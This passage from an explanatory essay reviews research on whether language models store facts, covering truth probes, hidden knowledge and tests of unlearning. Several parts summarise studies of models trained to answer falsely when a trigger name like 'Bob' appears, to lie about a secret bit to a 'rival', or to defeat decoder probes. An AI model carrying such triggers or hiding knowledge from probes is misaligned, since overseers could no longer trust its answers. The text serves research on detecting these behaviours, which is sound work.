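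At step 10,000 the model completed more than half of the facts, while the probe still performed poorly. But recall and probe performance rise together for most of training, so there is no long period of perfect recall without separation. The researchers suggest that a model trained on ordinary text keeps meeting new facts, which would make the phases less distinct. The two columns also don't measure quite the same thing, because the probe was tested on whether the preceding statements were true and the completion test was about the final one. Before any training the probe's AUROC was 0.38, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The researchers found no sign that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, and they present their mechanism as one possible route.

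I think the artificial network is the strongest evidence that a model can store facts without separating true statements from false ones, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in large models.

### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

The facts in the artificial network were easy to retrieve, but an earlier experiment produced facts that were harder to retrieve. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A typical biography has six sentences and begins, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." They trained language models from scratch on these biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people and asked the same questions about the other half.

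When trained on one biography per person, the models could recite the text but mostly couldn't answer questions about it. A companion paper with the same main title, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), gives a mean accuracy of 9.7 per cent. Accuracy rose to over 96.6 per cent when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. Some of the 9.7 per cent may be due to guessing, since many of the employers were in New York. Allen-Zhu and Li found that larger models, longer training and other fine-tuning settings didn't solve the problem.

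They used nearly linear probes to find where the models encoded the attributes. The probes predict the attribute itself, such as Princeton, rather than whether a statement is true. When a model had been trained on varied biographies of each person, the birth city was almost entirely readable from the activations at the person's name. With only one biography per person, the information was spread over the other words of the text.

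If the birth city always comes after the birth date, the model can learn to predict the city from the name and the date together, so it may fail on a question that contains only the name. When the sentences are shuffled, the city sometimes comes first, and the model has to predict it from the name alone.

Whether the model counts as storing Anya's birthplace therefore depends on the prompt. It produces "Princeton" when given the opening of her biography, but usually not when given a question with her name. A truth probe on "Anya Briar Forger was born in Princeton" would probably fail too, because this sentence also lacks the cue that the model learned to rely on, although the experiment didn't include that test. So the question and the probe could both fail even though the model can still reproduce the birthplace word for word.

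Other training text also affects whether a fact is retrievable. When the researchers varied the biographies of only some people, the "celebrities", accuracy rose significantly for the others too. When they mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the rest, though it had read only one biography of each. An ordinary language model reads both varied biographies and many questions, so its accuracy on facts that it saw in only one form may be higher than the 9.7 per cent above.

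### Facts that support new learning

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) looked for a similar difference in eleven pretrained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They call a fact active if the model can build on it when learning something new, and inert if the model can recall it but not build on it in a given task.

Their test starts with a relation that the model has already learned, such as which continent a place is in. They assigned a random animal to each possible answer, for example a crab to Europe and a zebra to Asia, and fine-tuned the model to say that the emblem of Paris shows a crab. The fine-tuning data didn't mention continents. If the model then gives Munich a crab too, it must have used something that Paris and Munich share.

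Before fine-tuning, the researchers fitted a linear probe to predict the continent from the activation at the place name, and tested it on places it hadn't been fitted to. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy strongly predicted whether the animals carried over to new places. The correlations within the eleven models were between 0.87 and 0.92, and remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers controlled for four other factors, including how well the model recalled the original relation and how often the names occurred in training text.

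The model's errors fit this pattern. If it wrongly gave Munich a zebra, one can translate the zebra back into "Asia". These translated answers were more often among the probe's top choices than among those of the model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model thus seems to rely on roughly the information the probe can read, even where the original model could have given a better answer.

As with the biographies, recall and linear readability at a name don't always occur together for real facts in recent models. But the study doesn't alter readability and measure the result, so it can't show that readability causes the generalisation. It also measures whole relations, and each answer had to apply to at least five subjects, which excludes anything specific to one person, such as a full birth date. The probe may classify Munich correctly from what it has in common with other European places,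 without any record of Munich's continent in particular, so a readable relation is weak evidence about any single fact in it.

### Probes that succeed without the fact

Some information that a probe finds was never in the model's weights. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested saved versions of Pythia-6.9B on sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". By step 512, a probe could tell from the last activation whether the subject was singular or plural with 93 per cent accuracy, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. The artificial network showed the reverse order, giving right answers long before the probe worked. But recognising that "keys" is plural doesn't require a stored fact, because the word is in the prompt.

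The same study shows that a probe can perform well even when the model is untrained. One task used stories in which two people go to a store, one of them waits, and the other gives an object to someone. The probe had to identify the recipient from the activation at the end. On an untrained network with random weights, its accuracy was 0.928, where 0.5 is chance. Random computations can still preserve some information about the position of each name, and the probe learned to use it because it was trained with labels.

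Another task, closer to a truth test, asks the model whether a claim such as "84 is greater than 64" is true or false. A probe was 89 per cent accurate on the untrained network and 99 per cent accurate on the fully trained one, though the trained model itself chose correctly between "True" and "False" only 51 per cent of the time. He and colleagues suggest that the probe learned a value for each number. They reject the reading that the model recognises true comparisons but fails to say so, which one might accept without the untrained comparison.

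If the probe adds 84 points for "84" in first place, subtracts 64 for "64" in second place, and scores other numbers the same way, the total is positive exactly when the claim that the first number is larger is true. The activation only has to preserve which numbers appeared and where, because the probe makes the comparison.

This also explains why an untrained network doesn't always give such results. On statements about animal classes, for example, Bao and colleagues' probes were near chance on a network with random weights. Adding one score per number is enough to tell whether a number comparison is true, but adding a score for the city to a score for the country can't tell us whether Lyon is in France if every city and every country appears equally often in true and false sentences. The sum then leads to the same contradiction as the linear probe before layer normalisation. An untrained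 network's results on one kind of statement are therefore a poor guide to its results on another.

Balancing the words in true and false statements matters when testing facts about people. Suppose the true statements give real birthplaces, many of which are London or New York, and the false ones give towns drawn at random from an atlas. A probe that measures only how common a town's name is would then do well. Swapping the birthplaces among the people on the list removes this cue, because each place then occurs as often in false statements as in true ones.

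Swapping birthplaces between people doesn't remove cues that depend on a combination of words, such as a French-sounding name paired with a French town. A tester could reduce the problem by swapping only among people with similar names.

### Allowing "neither" or "uncertain"

A probe with two verdicts must label every statement true or false, including statements about which the model has no information. Ordinary CCS also penalizes undecided results. For a question about an invented town, "Yes" and "No" should ideally both score low, say 0.1 each. The consistency loss for these scores is (0.1 − 0.9)² = 0.64, which is very high. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 avoid this loss, but they have the highest confidence loss of any consistent pair.

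*Does It Know?* (2023) proposes uncertainty-detecting CCS, which learns from unlabelled data to classify a text as true, false or uncertain. Across several models and tasks, its accuracy improved when the texts it classified as uncertain were left out. This shows that its true-or-false answers are more likely to be wrong for those texts, but not whether the model lacks the fact or the probe fails to read it.

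Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call a statement true if its support in the model's knowledge reaches one threshold, false if the support for its negation reaches another, and neither if both fall short. They trained a supervised probe to tell the three apart, using 876 plain sentences about invented cities, 2,750 about real ones, and similar sets about drugs and word meanings. One of the invented drug sentences says that Alostat treats "candigemia".

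The probe examines every token of a sentence and learns which ones carry the signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" can provide a signal, because the words before it don't make the sentence true or false. Three probes detect "true", "false" and "neither", and a further step turns their outputs into probabilities. Conformal prediction then uses labelled examples to determine which verdicts remain possible. With a target of 90 per cent, the remaining verdicts should include the right one for at least nine statements in ten. This rate is an average over statements like the labelled ones, so it doesn't guarantee the result for any particular statement.

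Averaged over 16 models, the three-way probe classified statements much better than the two-way ones, and transferred better to subjects that it wasn't trained on. Asking the models directly couldn't replace the probe, because they tended to overuse one answer. The researchers also pushed activations along the "true" direction just before the answer, and compared the effect on the right answer with the effect on a random word. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations for the three-way probe and 0.16 for a simple two-way probe. Bürger and colleagues' probe, which allows for negation, reached 0.41 but was worse at classifying the statements.

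The "neither" verdict is less reliable than its high accuracy suggests. All the examples of "neither" have invented names, and all the real places are labeled "true" or "false", whether or not the model has learned about them, so the researchers' own objection to human labels still applies. A probe could also learn to give the "neither" verdict merely by detecting invented names. Success on invented drugs after training on invented cities doesn't rule this out, because an unfamiliar-looking name would be a useful cue in both.

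Recent news offers a more natural test, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest for future work. *Does It Know?* had already introduced a small dataset of true and falsified facts from dated news articles. A tester can select events that happened after a model's training data ends. The model can't have stored these events, but the people and places are real and often familiar. Some events are easy to guess, so a confident verdict would still need checking against what a well-informed person could have predicted.

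Even a perfectly honest "neither" would describe the model's activations and not everything in its weights. During its first phase, the artificial network would have deserved that verdict on almost all of the 512 facts that it could complete. The combinations of probe result and storage all occur:

| | The model stores the facts | The model does not store the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The probe separates true from false | The artificial network after about 7,500 batches | Untrained Pythia-6.9B on "84 is greater than 64" (89 per cent accuracy) |
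| The probe does not separate them | The artificial network between about 1,000 and 7,500 batches | Untrained Llama-3.1-8B on animal classes (AUROC 0.50 to 0.58) |

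## Correct answers that the model ranks highly but does not give

The artificial network in the previous section gave right answers long before a probe could separate true from false. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for the reverse in ordinary language models, where a probe ranks the right answer first but the model never gives it. They call this hidden knowledge and report it in all three models they tested. But their probe is supervised, so some of the knowledge it appeared to reveal may have come from its labels.

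### Counting pairs of answers

A single answer is a poor measure of what a model knows, because the model may answer differently if someone rewords the question or samples again. Gekhman and colleagues therefore collect many candidate answers, give each a score, and compare every right answer with every wrong one. Their measure, K, is the share of these pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Suppose the question is which country Lyon is in:

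| Answer | Right? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| France | yes | 0.7 |
| Switzerland | no | 0.4 |
| The French Republic | yes | 0.3 |
| Belgium | no | 0.2 |
| Canada | no | 0.1 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. "France" scores higher than all three wrong answers, while "The French Republic" scores higher than two but lower than "Switzerland", so K is 5/6, or 0.83. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0. K resembles an AUROC calculated for one question at a time, and random scores give a K of about 0.5.

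### Internal and external scores

External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output. The researchers tried the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and self-verification, in which they showed the model a question with a proposed answer and measured how strongly it preferred the letter for "correct" to the letter for "incorrect". The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and proposed answer. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher average K than every external score.

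One of the questions for Gemma-2-9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Self-verification | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
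| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it scores both right answers below 0.5, so it would classify them as wrong if each were scored separately. The word "Volvo" in the question could also explain the correct ranking more simply. A probe that had learned that product names often include the maker's name would rank both Volvo answers first without any information about the bus.

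### Results on about 1,700 questions

The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician. For each question, they collected the model's default answer and 1,000 sampled answers. They added the dataset's answer when it was missing, which happened for 64 per cent of questions. A larger model from another family judged which candidates were right. The researchers labelled 1,080 examples by hand and estimated that the judging model was over 99 per cent accurate, though most cases were easy.

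The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all four relations in all three models. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. Self-verification was always the best external score, so these gaps are not just due to models being better at checking answers than at producing them.

For 56 per cent of the questions, every answer the model sampled was wrong. For 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never generated it. The share falls to 7.2 per cent if we count only questions where the model sampled no right answer in any wording and gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1 per cent. These cases are too common to be luck. The paper's figures imply more than 200 candidates per spouse question, so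 a random ranking would put the dataset's answer first in fewer than one in 200 such questions.

The probe was much less impressive at choosing among the answers the models did sample. Its top choice was right for 23.7 per cent of questions, compared with 21.2 per cent for the models' default answers. The samples contained a right answer for 44.3 per cent of questions, so the probe picked a right answer in only about half of those cases. A high rank from this probe is therefore fairly weak evidence about any single fact.

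### What the labels could have added

To train the probe, Gekhman and colleagues used 500 questions per relation that the model answered correctly by default. They paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model, so that the probe would learn to compare answers to the same question rather than to recognise questions the model can answer. They kept test questions out of the training set and removed marriages that appeared in both sets with the spouses reversed. They also avoided invented wrong answers, because a model assigns most of these a low probability and the probe might have learned to detect probability instead of correctness.

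These controls keep the tested facts out of the probe's training data, but the probe could still learn what a right answer usually looks like. One record label represents many musicians, so a probe could learn that a certain large label is often right. The paper doesn't describe removing record labels that were right answers in both training and testing. The spouse questions are better evidence because few people are the right answer to more than one of them, and the probe beat the external scores on those questions too. Even so, a shared surname or nationality makes a candidate more likely to be right, and training on answers marked right or wrong could teach the probe to give such cues more weight than they have in the model's output.

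Another problem is that the never-generated answers came from a database, while the model wrote all the other candidates, so they might stand out as tidy names of real people or companies. However, the model assigns them very low probability, so a probe that had learned only probability would have ranked them low.

A good check would be to rank the same candidates without the question, or after a question about something else. If "Volvo Buses" still came first, the probe would be responding to the name rather than to a fact about the B58.

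### Criticism and further tests

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran this kind of check by asking a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether conclusions followed from premises. The model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions and was wrong on half of them, while a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. A probe still reached 0.82 without the premises, which means that much of the signal came from the conclusion's wording. On invalid conclusions that merely swapped who did what, the AUROC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the probe was evidently using the logic as well as the wording.

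The paper cites *Inside-Out* and argues that most hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. The model always said "yes", but only because the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" was above the threshold every time. The gap had an AUROC of 0.89, and moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

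But this doesn't explain the 40 per cent gap. K depends only on the order of the answers, so a badly placed threshold can't lower it, and self-verification already uses the same kind of output score. The logic problems also don't require recalled facts. Villuri and colleagues' results on conclusions that models wrote themselves are more relevant. Ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model (0.947 against 0.818 under strict grading). Those models often failed by writing fragments, which is less of a problem when the answers are short names, but *Inside-Out* has no comparable baseline.

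Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's. Each probe read only the question and predicted whether the first model would answer correctly. On factual questions, the other model's activations worked about as well for two of the three models tested. This may be because the models being compared were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of these questions. Where they differed, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent, but they had no such advantage in maths. These results suggest that the model's own memory provides a small signal, at least for predicting whether it will answer correctly.

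Similarly, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* found that probes outperformed the models' answers by a smaller margin on knowledge benchmarks than on tests of truthfulness, bias or reasoning.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) offers a different interpretation of hidden knowledge. Its team, which included Gekhman and two other researchers from *Inside-Out*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without using probes. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the preceding text of the article, and as known if the model correctly answered four questions about it, including two that asked for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but couldn't recall 25 to 33 per cent without extra reasoning. Calderon and colleagues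 suggest that knowledge which seems accessible only through a probe may emerge with the right prompt, much as models could recite biographies that they couldn't use to answer questions. *Inside-Out* drew all 1,000 samples for each question from a single wording, so it didn't test this possibility.

### Errors planted with the name "Bob"

When Gemma fails to name the maker of the B58, nobody has independent evidence of whether it knows the fact. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, avoided this problem by training the errors into the models. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to follow a wrong rule when it contained "Bob". In one task, Bob's rule is that a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. When asked whether Toronto is in the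 Northern Hemisphere, the model should say "yes" for Alice and "no" for Bob.

Alice's answers show how well the model can do the task, and the researchers wrote the rule behind Bob's errors, so they have a known standard. Where Alice and Bob disagree, the researchers can see whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output. The absurd prefix that Burns and colleagues used doesn't allow this check, because they didn't control which errors it would cause.

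The results show how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's each probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. On hard questions, the ceiling averaged 0.87 and the floor averaged 0.53.

| Probe | Alice's questions → Bob's | Alice's easy questions → Bob's hard ones | All questions → Bob's hard ones |
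|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 | not applicable |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

In each column, the researchers fitted the probes on the questions before the arrow and tested them on those after it. The last column is closest to how unsupervised probes are meant to be used, because fitting only on Alice's questions requires knowing when the model is truthful. In that column, CCS recovered just 15 per cent of the gap, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.58, even with labels used to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

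A probe trained on the right answers could read them from Bob's prompts almost as well as from Alice's (0.862 against 0.867), so the information was present in both. CCS may have done poorly because the answer the model is about to give also differs between the halves of each pair. In a mixture of Alice's and Bob's questions, that answer is sometimes true and sometimes false, so CCS could detect it instead of truth, much as it could with "Banana". The wording of the prompts also affected the results. On Mistral-7B, when every prompt ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, principal component analysis recovered 67 per cent of the gap instead of 35, and CCS recovered 39 instead of 23.

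CCS did have the advantage that it rarely switched to Bob's errors. If it worked on Alice's questions, it usually worked on Bob's. Supervised probes needed a suitable middle layer, because in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output.

Jayabahu (2026) gives an extreme example in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. He trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In ally prompts, the true bit and the expected answer are the same, so the labels can't determine which a probe learns. A last-layer probe fitted only on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts, while one fitted on both reached 1.000. The prompt states the bit, so the experiment tests whether a probe can read it from the activations, not whether the model recalls a fact.

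The planted errors also provide less evidence about stored facts than the averages suggest. The models barely learned Bob's errors about capitals and authors, so there was almost no gap to recover. The hemisphere task is more useful. On its hard questions, the supervised probe recovered 92 per cent of the gap, while CCS recovered 52 per cent, or 9 per cent when fitted on all the data. Fine-tuning also trained the models to give the right answers in Alice's prompts, which may have made those answers easier to find than a fact that a model fails to express after ordinary training.

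### Ranking answers without labels

Gekhman and colleagues didn't test an unsupervised probe, but their measure, K, could be applied to one. A researcher could turn each candidate answer into a contrast pair, such as "Is the Volvo B58 made by BMW? Yes" and the same question with "No", then rank the candidates by their CCS predictions. Reversing the probe's direction would change K to 1 − K, so a K of 0.9 is evidence of knowledge only if the researcher chose the direction without looking at the answers being tested.

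Fitting the probe to these candidates would probably fail because wrong answers outnumber right ones by about 60 to 1. The variance due to truth is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers, so it would be only about 6 per cent of its value in a balanced set. CCS and principal component analysis would probably find a feature that varies more, such as whether the candidate is a familiar name.

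It would be better to fit the probe on a balanced set from another subject, such as cities paired with right and wrong countries, and then use it unchanged to rank spouses. Balancing that set takes some labels, but none of them would teach the probe what a typical spouse looks like. Bao and colleagues had some success with a supervised version of this idea, using probes trained on plain statements to filter out false answers sampled from a model. To support the same claim as *Inside-Out*, an unsupervised probe would have to rank answers better than self-verification does. The right spouse should also no longer rank first when the question names someone else.

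## Testing a model that was trained to forget Harry Potter

Developers sometimes need to know whether a model holds a fact they want to delete. The text it came from may be under copyright, or someone may have invoked the European right to erasure. Retraining a large model without that text usually costs too much, so developers try unlearning, a short round of extra training meant to remove specific information without affecting the rest. Unlearning is also a useful test case for probes because researchers can check beforehand that the model holds the information.

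Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama-2-7b-chat forget the Harry Potter books. Penalising the model for predicting the books' text works badly, because most of that text is ordinary English. For example, penalising "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" would mostly damage the model's ability to interpret "my name is". They therefore estimated, for each word, what a model that had never read the books would have predicted.

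Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4 to list about 1,500 expressions from the books with generic substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Tom" for "Ron". They swapped these into the text and recorded the original model's predictions. They also trained a second copy of the model further on the books. Wherever this copy gave a word a higher score than the original model did, they lowered that word's score by five times the difference. Then they trained the original model on the unaltered text, with the resulting generic words as targets. This took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the model's original training.

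After this training, the model continued "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". The researchers also measured familiarity, a score for how often the model's continuations of 300 prompts contained material from the books. Familiarity fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on general benchmarks dropped only slightly. The model retained a few traces of the books, such as "Mudblood", the wizards' insult for people with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich warned that people might find more traces with other methods, and released the model so that others could look for them.

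### CCS on the original and altered models

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, suspected that the familiarity score made the unlearning method look more effective than it was, because a model gets a high score only by writing words like "Hogwarts", which the training had suppressed. So they used GPT-4 to create 1,239 trivia questions, each with a right answer, an easy wrong answer and a hard wrong answer. For a question about the name of Harry's owl, the easy version offers Hedwig or Garfield, and the hard version offers Hedwig or Errol, another owl in the books.

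In tests, the altered model's familiarity with Harry Potter was 77 per cent lower than the original's. The gap was much smaller when the models only had to choose A or B, and the altered model did better than the original when they had to answer in a sentence.

CCS was one of two kinds of probe that they fitted to the two-choice questions, along with supervised linear probes. They fitted a separate probe to every layer of each model, using activations at the last token. For CCS, they used labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "right". The paper plots the accuracies and describes them in words:

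| Wrong answers | Supervised probes | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Similar on both models, and well above the original model's own answers | Similar on both models and above the original model's own answers, but much worse in some layers of the altered model |
| Hard | Slightly worse on the altered model, but above the original model's own answers on both | Barely as good as each model's own answers, and uneven across layers |

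Lynch and colleagues suggest that CCS found some other consistent feature in the layers where it did badly. They conclude that the altered model represents the books' content about as well as the original does.

The CCS results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The baseline was the models' own answers, and the comparison didn't include a model that had never been trained on the books. Such a model might do well on the easy questions, where general knowledge is enough to rule out Garfield as an owl or Professor Charles Xavier, from the X-Men comics, as the Potions teacher at Hogwarts. The hard questions depend more on knowledge of the books, and on those CCS found little that the models' own answers didn't already show. The supervised probes did better, but they were trained on labelled questions about the same books, so they may have learned which names are often right.

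### What a fall to chance would mean

Because Lynch and colleagues fitted new probes to the altered model, similar accuracy before and after suggests that right and wrong answers were still separated. A fall to chance could have meant that the facts were gone, but it would have had other possible explanations. The training might have rotated the truth direction, so that true and false answers are still separated but along a different line. It might also have shifted all the activations by the same amount, which can push every score to one side of an old probe's threshold without changing their order. A uniform shift wouldn't affect CCS, which only compares the two halves of a pair. Or the model might still store the facts without separating true from false, as the artificial network did early in its training.

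A few comparisons can narrow this down:

| Result after unlearning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The old probe fails, but a refitted one works | The separation survived, but its direction or position changed |
| Refitted probes fail on the books and on unrelated facts | The training damaged the separation in general |
| Refitted probes fail on the books but work on unrelated facts | The model no longer separates true from false for the books, though it may still store the facts |
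| Refitted probes work, but equally well on a model that never read the books | The questions don't measure knowledge of the books |

The unrelated facts should include some from neighbouring subjects. Lynch and colleagues found that the altered model had lost familiarity with four of five related areas, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films, so the training had affected more than its knowledge of the books.

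The last comparison would ideally use Llama-2 retrained without the books, but that would mean repeating the 184,000 GPU-hours of training. *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning, and *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) instead use ICLM-7B, which was not pretrained on the series. ICLM-7B is a different model, though, and other text in its training data may mention Hedwig.

### Retraining on some of the deleted facts

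Researchers can also look for leftover knowledge by training the altered model a little more. When Lynch and colleagues trained it on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, its familiarity with the series rose close to the original model's. But the same characters appear throughout the series, so this training may have retaught the model what it had lost rather than revealed what it still knew.

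Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the model's original weights would have been slightly different. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights after unlearning would not differ predictably between the two cases. In the notation of information theory, with θ for the original weights, U for the unlearning process and Y for the answer, this is

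I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about the other.

To estimate whether any information remains, researchers choose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They apply unlearning to all of them, retrain the model on four fifths (628 facts in their experiments), and test it on the remaining 157. The retraining data doesn't include those answers or help the model guess them, so if accuracy rises well above that of a model that never learned the facts, the information must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

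They mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. Gradient difference penalises the model for predicting the unwanted text while training it normally on other text. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disturbs the activations on the unwanted topic. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The facts came from lists of twentieth-century events, a general-knowledge benchmark, and questions about biological and computer security. Deeb and Roger measured success as a recovery rate:

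recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, as long as unlearning did little damage to the model's other knowledge. The rate overstates how much knowledge came back, because the questions have four options and a model can get some right by guessing. If the original model scores 80 per cent, a rate of 88 per cent means the retrained model scores about 70 per cent, while pure guessing would score 25 per cent and count as a rate of 31 per cent. After allowing for guessing, the retrained model would have recovered about five sixths of the original's advantage over guessing.

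Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented facts. They taught the model random birth years for random names and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was still high with RMU but below 35 per cent with the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model was nearly perfect on them, as one would expect after fine-tuning, retraining recovered almost nothing with those two methods. An earlier version of the experiment, in which some names accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays, had seemed to show recovery for invented facts too.

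Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to undo. Many tests of unlearning personal information use invented people whose details the model has only just learned through fine-tuning. Those tests could overstate how thoroughly a method removes a real person's details learned in the original training.

They also built a case where they knew the information was still in the model. They taught the model birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half. The model also had to keep answering questions about other people's birth years, so it couldn't suppress the whole subject. Accuracy on the people it was meant to forget fell to 35 per cent, and retraining brought it back to 83 per cent.

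Success in this test is better evidence that the model stores a fact than a probe's success is. A probe may succeed because of wording or its labels, but here the control model limits how much such cues could contribute. Failure is also somewhat better evidence that the fact is missing, because a probe can only read what the model computes from a particular input, while retraining can change the computation so that the model retrieves the fact again. Deeb and Roger note that probes on models altered with RMU don't reach high accuracy, even though prompting can still extract the information.

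Retraining on some of the facts might not reveal the others if each fact was hidden in a different way. A successful result shows that information about many of the 157 facts remained, but not which ones, because a model has a one-in-four chance of guessing any single answer correctly.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) reads a model's activations at each option of a multiple-choice question and treats the option that scores highest along a fitted direction as the one the model "recognises". After unlearning, this readout fell to its level on questions whose answers the model never knew. Dingeto proposes using it to verify unlearning, but acknowledges that retraining can bring some of the facts back.

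One model Dingeto tested was a version of Zephyr-7B that other researchers had altered and released. Deeb and Roger retrained what appears to be the same model, altered with RMU, and recovered most of its lost accuracy. If the two are the same, the weights still contained the facts even though the activations looked like those of a model that had never learned them. A readout at the level expected for facts the model never knew would then not prove that the facts had been deleted, even with a sensible baseline.

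More powerful probes can find information that simple ones miss. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a new output layer, called a decoder, for each layer of an unlearned model. Unlike a truth probe, a decoder generates the answer itself. They trained the decoders on some of the "forgotten" questions and tested them on others. One test question, drawn from news articles, was in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Models unlearned with three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. The decoders applied to activations three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005, for all three models.

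The paper also explains how this is possible. A model's output layer gives every word a score, and only the differences between scores affect the word probabilities. If moving the activation in some direction raises all the scores equally, the output stays the same. Unlearning can therefore leave the answer encoded along a direction that doesn't affect the output, where a new decoder can still read it. RMU had looked robust in earlier tests with linear probes and multiple-choice questions, but these decoders recovered a lot of knowledge from models altered with it.

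A decoder of this kind has far more weights than a truth probe, though, and it learns from answers to related questions. One question about an article could be in the training set and another in the test set, which Deeb and Roger's requirement of independent facts would rule out. Running the same decoders on a model that had never read the articles would show how much the decoders had learned from their own training.

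Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained models to defeat the decoders. The decoder's answer to the stag-party question became "2 Silicon Valley techies". After some retraining on the forgotten news, these models reproduced 61 per cent less of the text word for word than models treated with an earlier method designed to resist retraining, but their recall of facts was only 19 per cent lower. Retraining can apparently recover a good deal even after a model has been trained against probes.

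Changing a model's activations can test whether the rest of the model can use knowledge that survives unlearning. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) distinguishes tests that only read activations from tests that swap them between two models given the same input. If an activation from the unlearned model still leads to the answer "2005" when placed in the original model, the fact survived up to that layer in a form that the original's later layers can use. This test doesn't require training a probe.

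Retraining results also depend on the unlearning method. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods that push a model's outputs away from the unwanted text are generally better at resisting retraining on the same subject, while methods that disturb activations are better at resisting retraining on a different subject. A developer who tries only one kind of retraining could therefore mistake resistance to that retraining for removal of the knowledge. According to *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), no single measurement reliably predicts whether someone can recover suppressed knowledge.

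The best available evidence that a fact has been removed is that several different tests, including retraining, do no better on the altered model than on one that never learned the fact. Deeb and Roger's definition suggests a more direct check. A developer could train one copy of a model on text saying that an invented person was born in 1958 and another on text saying 1965, apply the same unlearning to both, and see whether any test reveals which copy learned which year. Doing this with a real person's birth year would require repeating the original training with a different date.

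## Testing whether a model holds facts about a named person

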